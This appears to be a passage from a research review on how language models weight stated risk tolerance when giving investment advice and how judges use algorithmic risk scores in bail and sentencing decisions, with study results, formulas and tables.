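| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |
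| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |

Relying heavily on one fact is sometimes reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, all four models gave the most weight to whether the client was saving for education. A sensible adviser would also decide mainly on that fact, because the menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to clients who aren't saving for education.

Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web for interest rates and market news before advising. When search was optional, the models almost never used it. With required search, the models spread each client's money over more products, but all three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios. The similarity of two portfolios is the sum of the smaller holding in each product divided by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and another has 30% and 70%, their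 similarity is (30 + 40)/(60 + 70), or 0.54. With search, average similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.42 for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 0.26 for GPT-4o. The researchers think that searching drew the newer models towards the same set of current products.

Search did not reliably reduce the advice's dependence on risk tolerance either. Risk tolerance's share in GPT-4o's advice on cash fell from 82% to 42%, but its share in GPT-5.4 Mini's advice on stocks rose from 54% to 63%.

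### How much it should decide

In the simplest textbook model of portfolio choice, heavy reliance on risk tolerance is correct. The best share of savings to hold in stocks is

expected return above a safe investment / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Suppose stocks return an average of 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). A client whose risk aversion is 2.5 should hold 0.05/(2.5 × 0.04), or 50%, in stocks, and a client whose risk aversion is 5 should hold 25%. Ross and Lo acknowledge that other researchers regard the models' reliance on risk tolerance as broadly appropriate because the formula does not include age, income or wealth.

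But the formula assumes that the client has no wages and no date by which they need the money. Two clients with the same risk aversion of 5 may need to put very different shares of their savings in stocks. One is retired with $500,000 in savings and should put a quarter of it in stocks. The other is 30 and has $20,000 in savings and a secure job whose future wages are worth $480,000 today. If those wages are as safe as a bond, this client should also hold a quarter of their total wealth in stocks. That is $125,000, so all $20,000 of the savings should go into stocks. The date matters too, as with the home buyers who need their deposit next year.

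Other tests have been more favourable to the models. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, obtained portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and found that the advice was generally suitable and took account of important investor characteristics. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice would bring people closer to the theory of saving over a lifetime, with larger savings buffers, more diversified stock funds and a share of stocks that falls with age.

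Whether models account for a client's wealth and debts is more doubtful. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports a test of leading models on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, each in its own language. The models did not take the household's assets and debts into account, even when the question stated them. Their advice was also nearly uniform across countries, but their explanations mentioned local conditions, so a client could easily believe that the advice was more personal than it was.

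These findings are compatible because an adviser can respond sensibly to risk tolerance and age and still neglect a client's debts. Ross and Lo's invented clients include unlikely combinations, such as people in their twenties with millions in savings. A different mix of clients would change their surrogate weights. They give strong evidence that one answer dominates, but that evidence can't show how much weight the answer should have.

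### The same client, asked twice

Heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance is a bigger problem because people's answers change. Bakshi and colleagues used the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American government survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, from none to substantial. Among 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009. The financial crisis came between the interviews and must have changed some people's minds, but the average answer hardly moved. In a separate study with no crisis in between, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 after six months.

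The researchers then gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households, each with at least $5,000 in financial assets, and asked what percentage to hold in stocks. They asked about each household twice, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept every other fact the same. The table shows how many percentage points the advice moved for four of the models.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same question asked twice |
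|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that very little of the movement came from randomness in the models. Rewording the question or telling the model it had a fiduciary duty to the client made little difference. With the original question, two pieces of advice to the same household differed on average by about half as much as the typical difference between households.

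In a further test, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households to the models, pairing each household with every risk-tolerance answer from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, the most cautious, two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recommended no stocks for all 100 households, regardless of age, wealth or how long they could invest.

Advice was least stable for younger clients, moving by an average of 20 points for those under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models also moved their advice further for each change than they did for older clients, because they limited how much older clients put in stocks. Advice also moved more for poorer households than for richer ones, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, income and education.

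This failure differs from ignoring risk tolerance. A model that ignored risk tolerance would give cautious and adventurous clients the same portfolio, and a developer could improve its advice by making it give more weight to what clients say. Here, that change would make the advice vary even more.

### Discounting an unreliable answer

A statistical method from psychological testing shows how far the advice should move if the answer is partly noise. The adviser starts from the answer that the client's other facts predict and moves only part of the way towards the answer the client gave. The best fraction is

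(ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

where ρ is the answer's reliability, measured by the correlation between the two interviews, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts explain. In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so the fraction is 0.26/0.79, or 0.33.

The four answers can be numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a client's age, income and savings predict a 2 (average risk) but the client chooses 3 (above-average risk), the adviser's estimate should be 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2), or 2.33. If the client answers 2 on another day, the estimate should be 2. GPT-6.1 Sol changes the share of stocks it recommends by about 27 points for each level, so taking the answers literally changes this client's share by about 27 points between the two days. Using the estimates would change it by about 9.

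None of the models discounted the answer this much by default. Bakshi and colleagues compared the models' advice with and without a statement that people almost always give the same answer again. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly in both cases, so they were already treating the answer as if it were very reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 discounted it the most, but still kept 77% of its response instead of 33%. By this standard, the models' advice moved between 2.4 and 3.3 times as far as it should have.

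That estimate depends on how much of the change in answers was noise. If some people's attitudes really changed, the answer's reliability is higher than 0.47. At a reliability of 0.68, the average for stated attitudes to risk in the six-month study, the models' advice moved 1.4 to 1.8 times as far as it should have. At 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice moved about the right amount, and the other six models' advice still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as it should have. The comparison also assumes that each model responds correctly to a reliable answer, which nobody has shown.

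The discount makes the advice worse for clients who mean what they say. If the client in the example really wants above-average risk, and GPT-6.1 Sol's usual response is right, the discounted advice is about 18 points too low. The formula also minimises the average squared error in guessing clients' attitudes, so it treats guessing too high and too low as equally bad, a defect that accurate guesses about tumours can share. A client who fears losses much more than missed gains would want the adviser to lean towards caution when in doubt.

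### A warning, more questions or one good question

Bakshi and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest was to warn the models in their instructions that about four in ten people change their answer within two years. This warning reduced the movement by 4 to 9 points for six of the models but hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol. Some models gave more weight to the client's age instead.

The warning also moved recommendations towards the middle. Clients who said they were unwilling to take any financial risk were recommended 22% stocks on average, up from 4%, while the recommended share fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those who gave the two boldest answers. The statistical method doesn't do this, because it moves each client towards what their own facts predict and leaves the average almost unchanged. The warning made the advice worse for clients who were genuinely cautious. A developer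 who wants to give a client's answer less weight should therefore do so in a separate calculation that others can check.

The second remedy was to add the client's answers to three questions about specific investments, such as how likely they would be to put 10% of their income into a growth fund. This steadied the advice for most models, but it also reduced the differences between clients' advice by about as much, and it lowered the recommended share of stocks by 6 to 12 percentage points. Better questions might help more. If three questions measured the same attitude equally well, and each had a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of (3 × 0.47)/(1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. Nobody has tested such questions on these models.

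The third remedy was to ask the client about a changed answer. In a scripted test with 200 households, the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one. The adviser asked whether the difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one version the client said the new answer was a mistake, and in another the client confirmed it. The table gives the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points.

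| How the model advised | New answer was a mistake | Change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| With the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the question and reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The ideal is a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. The warning halved both because it gave the model no way to tell a mistake from a real change. The question gave it a way to tell them apart, and this worked for every model. Putting the question and the reply into a single message worked almost as well, so the improvement came from the information rather than the conversation.

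This was an easy test, since a model only had to follow the client's last, unambiguous statement. Real clients may not know why they answered differently, and a new client has no earlier answer for an adviser to compare. Past choices could help in that case, as they did for the agents in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. Asking still has a clear advantage over discounting, because the adviser doesn't have to decide that the client is probably wrong. This avoids most of the conflict between obeying clients and serving their best interests.

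### Human advisers

Human advisers are an imperfect standard. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and members of the public to recommend a share of risky investments for imaginary investors. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory suggests, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. The professionals' advice depended more on their own risk aversion and income than the public's did. A client could therefore get a more cautious portfolio simply because the adviser was cautious.

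In 2026 Bakshi and the same three colleagues reported that a language model responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as either professional or lay advisers did. The human response, about one-third as strong, is close to what the reliability discount implies, but this doesn't show that the advisers had allowed for unreliable answers. Foerster and colleagues found in 2017 that human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, and an adviser who recommends the same portfolio to everyone will pass any test of consistency.

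Language models may also differ from professionals in how much risk they recommend overall. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared their advice to imaginary clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. However, the professionals' fees would have used up much of the difference, and the cases mainly involved wealthy investors. A model can be too cautious on average and still respond too strongly to each client's answer, so correcting one fault would not necessarily correct the other.

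### The models' own attitudes to risk

A model's default attitude to risk matters more when the client says nothing about risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with tasks that economists use on people. In one task, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. The models' bets ranged from nothing to the full $10. Each model's attitude to risk stayed fairly stable when the stakes rose, but models from the same family could differ widely, so an unannounced update could change the advice a client gets.

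The researchers then tested whether alignment training, which is meant to make a model harmless, helpful and honest, also changes its attitude to risk. They trained five models further on up to 178 examples of good answers. Mistral-7B, a small model with little earlier training of this kind, changed most, with its average bet falling from $5.65 to $1.05. Across the five models, a 10% increase in the score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in willingness to take risks.

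They also told Mistral-7B to adopt a particular attitude and then divide money between a stock fund and government bonds. The table shows how much it put in stocks, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Instruction | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| Be risk-neutral | 4.32 | 3.43 |
| Be risk-averse | 3.56 | 3.61 |

The training made Mistral-7B more cautious and almost unresponsive to the instruction. The second effect is worse for a client, because a cautious default does little harm if the client can change it.

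This may apply less to current models. GPT-4o, the most heavily aligned of the five, scored well on the ethical questions from the start, and the training hardly changed its attitude to risk. The estimate of 2% to 8% comes from only five models, even though each answered many times. The training also cut Mistral-7B's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so it may have damaged the model in other ways. A comparison with models trained on ethically neutral text would show whether the ethical content was responsible. The newer models that Bakshi and colleagues tested had presumably all had extensive alignment training, and they followed clients' stated risk tolerance very closely. Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models to choose for themselves, which is a different task from advising a client with a stated preference.

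Irrelevant images can also change how much risk a model takes. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models images unrelated to the investment, then asked them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant images increased the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct probabilities. A test of their forecasts would have missed this shift in their choices, which a client would have no reason to accept.

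### Whether clients notice

Clients' satisfaction is a poor test of whether advice suits them. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that users seemed insensitive to the quality of a model's advice. They were more satisfied with an adviser with an extroverted manner, even though it gave worse advice.

Rahman and colleagues found that personal details can make advice more persuasive without making it more suitable. They asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the AI's preferred ranking in advance, without regard to the person. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. In that group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and their new rankings tended to move closer to the AI's. They noticed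 the personalization and felt more influenced by it, but their ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness were not detectably higher.

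## Trials and court records of judges who receive risk scores

Most tests of AI investment advice use imaginary clients, but courts keep records of real decisions and what defendants did afterwards. American judges have received risk scores for many years, so researchers can use these records to check whether better predictions lead to better decisions. So far the scores have changed decisions only modestly, partly because judges often don't follow them.

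### Simulated gains in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied whether a computer could rank defendants by this risk better than judges did. They used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, trained a model on charges and criminal histories, and tested it on cases left out of the training data.

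Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have recognized the risk and released these defendants anyway because they thought jail would be worse. To test this, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Within the same courthouse, weekday and year, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If the judges differ only in how much risk they accept, the additional people a strict judge jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge releases.

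The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency and found that stricter judges did not choose whom else to jail in order of predicted risk. The second most lenient group could have drawn all its additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed 13 more of every 100 defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 more of every 100.

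Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that followed the model's ranking for everyone. Such a court would release some people whom the real judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. The researchers estimated this from the records of similar defendants whom judges had released. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could jail 41.8% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The results stayed broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges could see but the data did not record.

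### Omitted payoff bias

Omitted payoff bias is the error of judging a decision-maker by one outcome when others count too. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 40% risk of missing court and jails someone without children whose risk is 30%. The judge may have estimated both risks perfectly and released the parent for the children's sake, but the decision looks like a mistake if only missed court dates are counted. The bias makes a predictive model look better than it is, because the model is compared with the judge only on the outcome it was trained to predict.

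New York's bail law limits this problem by giving judges a narrow aim. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes that judges might care about. Their simulated ranking reduced every category of crime, including the most serious violence, and a suitable version reduced crime, jailing and racial disparities at the same time. A model trained on violent crime could have cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without detaining more people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the gains also held in a check for judges who favour defendants with jobs or spouses.

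These checks can't cover aims that nobody recorded. This matters less in New York bail hearings than elsewhere, because a judge who jails people for reasons outside the law is failing to apply the law's aims, however good the judge's predictions are. It matters more in sentencing, where the law requires judges to consider blame, punishment and deterrence as well as the chance of another offence, so a score for reoffending covers only part of the judge's task.

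### Young defendants in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, with a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, suggesting that they had other objectives.

Age was one of the clearest examples of conflict between risk scores and the courts' values. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same criminal record commit the same theft. The 20-year-old is more likely to offend again and gets a higher score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they regard young people as less to blame. A more accurate score would not remove this conflict, since the score is already right about the risk. Judges in Virginia often gave young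 defendants lighter sentences than recommended.

In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with higher risk scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. In the final version, they found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Judges also responded less to the recommendations over time.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a simulation in the study suggested that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislators might have accepted that increase, because they wanted fewer low-risk people in prison. The result is tentative because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same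 score.

A judge who departs from a recommendation to serve another objective can still be wrong to do so. Judges were also more lenient than recommended towards people who were married or employed, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. No lawful aim supports a longer sentence because of race, whereas a judge can defend leniency towards the young by pointing to a recognised aim of sentencing.

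### What a court may do with a score

The main American ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis argued that this violated due process, either because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, which prevented him from challenging the score, or because the method took gender into account.

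In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or let it determine whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Scores must also come with written warnings about their limitations (ProPublica, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, 2016). Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the decision but wrote separately that a judge who considers a score must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

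A Wisconsin judge who always sentenced as the risk score implied would violate the ruling, so researchers can't treat every departure from the score as an error. The written reasons that Abrahamson would require could show whether a judge doubted the prediction or had another aim.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a score from other changes in a court, which historical records can't fully do. In Dane County, Wisconsin, clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world trial of its kind. The judge could require cash bail, which defendants must deposit before they can leave jail, or accept a signature bond,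 a signed promise to return. A local formula turned the risk scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

The table gives interim results for 1,891 first arrests, with the shares calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
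| Signature bond, and a new offence followed | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, and no new offence followed | 52.4% | 53.1% |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it somewhat more often, but they required cash bail just as often. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines whether their decisions were more accurate. As in New York, some outcomes are missing, because nobody can see whether a person who had to post cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

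Random assignment gets around this problem because the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 0.7 points more of these defendants in one group, as in the last row, the judge must be requiring needless cash bail from 0.7 points fewer. The score therefore seems to have reduced false positives by 0.7 points and false negatives (the row above) by 1.1 points, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. In an updated version of these data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences.

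They also estimated that if the court had always followed the recommendations, cash bail would have risen to about 36% of cases, and more people would have had to post it needlessly. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall.

Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. For violent offences, the judge alone was clearly better than the recommendations alone for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence that bail might have prevented. By the threshold formula, such a person would not require bail unless the risk was at least 26%. For missed court dates, the ratio was 1.63 and the threshold was 62%. At lower ratios, the trial could not show which system was better. Many people have lower ratios, judging by the estimates that Chouldechova cites.

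### A harsher court in Utah

Judges in a second trial, in four Utah counties, started from almost the opposite position. They made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and required cash bail far more often than the tool recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests. In the table, "release" means release without cash bail, and the last column gives the share of defendants in the group without the score who were arrested again within two years.

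| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of cases without the score | Share of cases with the score | New arrest (without the score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% |
| Not release | Release | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| Not release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% |

Judges who did not see the score required cash bail in four out of five cases where the tool recommended release. Those decisions made up 52.7% of all cases without the score. Judges who saw the score still required cash bail in 72% of cases where the tool recommended release. The score reduced the overall share of cases with cash bail from about 82% to 76%. By the published percentages, about 16% of defendants had a new arrest without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

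It is hard to tell from the last column whether the judges or the tool were right. Among people whom the tool recommended for release, those who had to post bail were arrested more often (14.0%) than those whom the judges released. The judges may have noticed something that the tool missed, or bail itself may have done harm. But the people whom judges released against the tool's recommendation were arrested even more often, at 17.4%. It looks as if the judges misjudged which of these two groups was riskier, but the 14.0% may be lower because some people who couldn't pay bail spent time in jail, where they could not commit a new offence that counted.

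Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies with an odds ratio of 0.63 for imprisonment and 0.85 for reoffending. If courts would otherwise have imprisoned 40% of people, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean a sizable drop, to about 30%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Wisconsin trial, which had a much stronger design, found almost no effect. The review also found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, which they often override.

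### Other values or plain mistakes

Judges may override a risk score because they are serving aims it leaves out, or because they are worse at predicting than it is. Forcing them to follow the score would sacrifice those aims in the first case but improve decisions in the second.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates judges' predictions from their tolerance for risk. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges have long seen a risk score and frequently override it. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the tool only in being more lenient or severe will do as well as the algorithm at that release rate, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky will do better or worse.

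On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This was a small group, since the study included only 62 judges, but their methods differed in a plausible way. In a survey, they attached more importance than the less successful judges to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not include, and less to race and other demographic facts. Court records showed that the less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

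Omitted payoffs are a weaker explanation here than in Virginia, because these bail judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society. But a judge who jails fewer parents, for example, could still look like a poor forecaster.

Rambachan (2022) uses a stricter test for mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* shows that without further assumptions, no pattern of bail decisions can prove a mistake, because the judge could always have unusual values or know something missing from the data. The researcher therefore has to specify which facts may affect the judge's values. One version of the test allows for a judge who treats people of different races differently for reasons unrelated to risk, but assumes that past missed court dates matter only because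 they help predict future ones.

Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants who miss court 50% of the time and detains a group of the same race, of whom at most 35% would have missed court. (Comparing lenient and strict judges gives such upper limits.) No view about how bad jail is can justify that choice, because a judge who accepts a 50% risk from one group should accept 35% from the other, unless something besides race and risk matters. Private information can't justify it either, since both figures describe the groups as the judge selected them, using whatever information the judge had.

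At least 20% of the New York judges failed Rambachan's test, which a judge fails only if no values that the assumptions allow could explain the decisions. These judges reacted too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risks. The figure is lower than the 90% in the other city partly because Angelova and colleagues used a different test, which counts a judge as worse than the algorithm if the algorithm predicts better at the same release rate. The remaining New York judges may also have made mistakes, since 20% is a minimum.

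Rambachan then simulated handing decisions to an algorithm and judged the results by both missed court dates and the number of people detained. When the algorithm replaced these judges only in the very low-risk and very high-risk cases where they made mistakes, the worst-case result never declined and improved by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could improve the result or make it up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to detention. Automation is therefore easiest to defend where the judge's choice is a mistake under any reasonable values, because in other cases a court would first have to decide how bad detention is.

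Some apparent mistakes by judges reflect errors or gaps in the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple decision rules to more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any good rule. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county or a detail of the case that was missing from the database.

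The magistrates' rules also differed. They treated similar cases alike 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% when different magistrates did. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so the outcome for a young defendant depended heavily on which magistrate was working that day. One may have seen youth mainly as a risk and the other as a reason for leniency, as in Virginia, but the study did not measure later conduct, so it can't show whether they differed in values or in predictions.

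### A score and a recommendation

Judges may also depart from a score to protect themselves. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that this can push judges towards harsher decisions than the law intends. Avoiding blame is another payoff that the score omits, but it serves neither the defendant nor the public.

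Kentucky provides useful evidence because it introduced a risk score long before it introduced a recommendation. Officials gave each defendant points, such as seven for an offence committed while another case was pending and two for past misdemeanour convictions. A total of up to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the judge saw only the category. In the months before June 2011, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone in these two categories, while the points stayed the same.

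*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants just below the cut-off of 14 with those just above it, before and after the change. Someone with a pending case, a misdemeanour conviction, a past failure to appear and a history of drug abuse would have 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13 points, and the judge would now see a recommendation for release. A serious felony charge would add one point and remove the recommendation. Decisions to release without money bail became about 40% more common for defendants just below the cut-off, relative to defendants just above it.

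The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase could have come from the prediction. Albright estimated that judges had already used the category in about 80% of cases and put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40%. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a score to see that these people were low-risk, so the recommendation most likely worked by shifting some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature.

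Unlike a bare score, a recommendation contains a decision threshold. In Kentucky, legislators chose that threshold, and it changed decisions more than a score and a recommendation together did in the Wisconsin trial. The two courts differed in many ways, notably that Kentucky's recommendation made leniency easier for judges to defend, whereas Wisconsin's was on average harsher than the judge's own decisions. A recommendation can also spread a bad threshold. McKay mentions that new recommendations in a different setting increased the detention of immigrants.

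### Scoring every possible decision

A risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, so it doesn't show whether bail would help. Some people commit offences whatever the judge decides, and others may do so because of the decision, for example after losing a job while in jail. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score, which estimates the outcome under each possible decision and combines the estimates with utilities for those outcomes. The ordinary risk score is a special case in which only the outcome after release matters.

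With two decisions and one bad outcome, there are four types of defendant. Suppose a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and requiring cash bail as a loss of 0.3, which covers the harm to the defendant and the expense to the public.

| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0 | 0.3 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1 | 0.3 |
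| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 1.3 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.3 |

Bail is the better decision only for the preventable type. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. The first has 60 safe and 40 preventable defendants, and the second has 50 safe, 10 backlash, 10 preventable and 30 hopeless. In both groups 40 people would be arrested after release, so a perfectly accurate risk score would give every defendant a 40% risk of arrest.

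Releasing either group produces a loss of 40. Requiring bail from the first group produces a loss of 100 × 0.3 = 30, so bail is better. In the second group, bail prevents 10 arrests but causes 10 others, so the loss is 30 + 40 = 70 and release is better. A court that used only the risk score and a 30% threshold would require bail from everyone in both groups. Improving the prediction would not correct this, because the score already predicts its target outcome perfectly.

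Nobody can tell for certain which type a defendant is, since a court can't both release someone and require bail from the same person. But the court can compare the two decisions without knowing this. The harm of bail for each group is 30 plus the number of people arrested after bail, so the court needs only the arrest rate under each decision. This works because the harms add up. If the harm of one outcome depended in a more complicated way on what would have happened under the other decision, the data would not be enough to calculate it.

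Estimating the two rates still requires the strong assumption that the researchers could see everything relevant to future arrests that led judges to choose bail. This is more believable in Utah than in most places because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files that the judges had used, including the police officers' written accounts of each arrest. They used a language model to turn these accounts into numbers for the analysis. In a court where judges talk to defendants and lawyers, researchers using the same method could mistake a judge's insight for an effect of bail.

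A triage score can also include regret. A judge might think it worse to require bail from someone who would have avoided a new arrest without it than from someone who would not. Suppose a new arrest counts as a loss of 1, bail prevents every new arrest but counts as a loss of 0.3, and each needless use of bail adds 0.5 in regret. For a defendant with risk p, the expected loss is then 0.3 + 0.5 × (1 − p) with bail and p with release. The two are equal at p = 0.8/1.5, so the threshold for requiring bail rises from 30% to 53%. A judge choosing only between bail and release could get the same result by changing the ordinary losses, but regret can express preferences that ordinary losses can't when there are more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

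Imai and colleagues recalculated the Utah results with many different utilities. They fixed the loss from a new arrest after release at 1, then varied three values from 0 to 1: the loss from cash bail, the loss from an arrest after bail, and the regret. They did the same for missed court dates and violent offences.

- As the cost of cash bail rose, decisions made with the Public Safety Assessment came out ahead over a wider range of the other utilities. This fits the finding that judges who saw it required bail less often.
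- A small amount of regret generally widened that range further. Larger amounts did less, because the researchers' formula also increases the penalty for releasing someone whose offence bail would have prevented.
- Raising the cost of an offence after bail usually favoured the assessment too. For violent offences without regret, it had the opposite effect.
- For some combinations, the data could not show whether the assessment helped or harmed.

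The researchers also searched for the best simple rule for each set of utilities. When the utilities included a little regret and the penalty for using cash bail stayed the same, penalizing missed court dates after bail produced a rule that used much less bail than ignoring them did. A court could therefore keep the same view of how bad bail is and still change its policy once it considered whether bail gets defendants to return to court.

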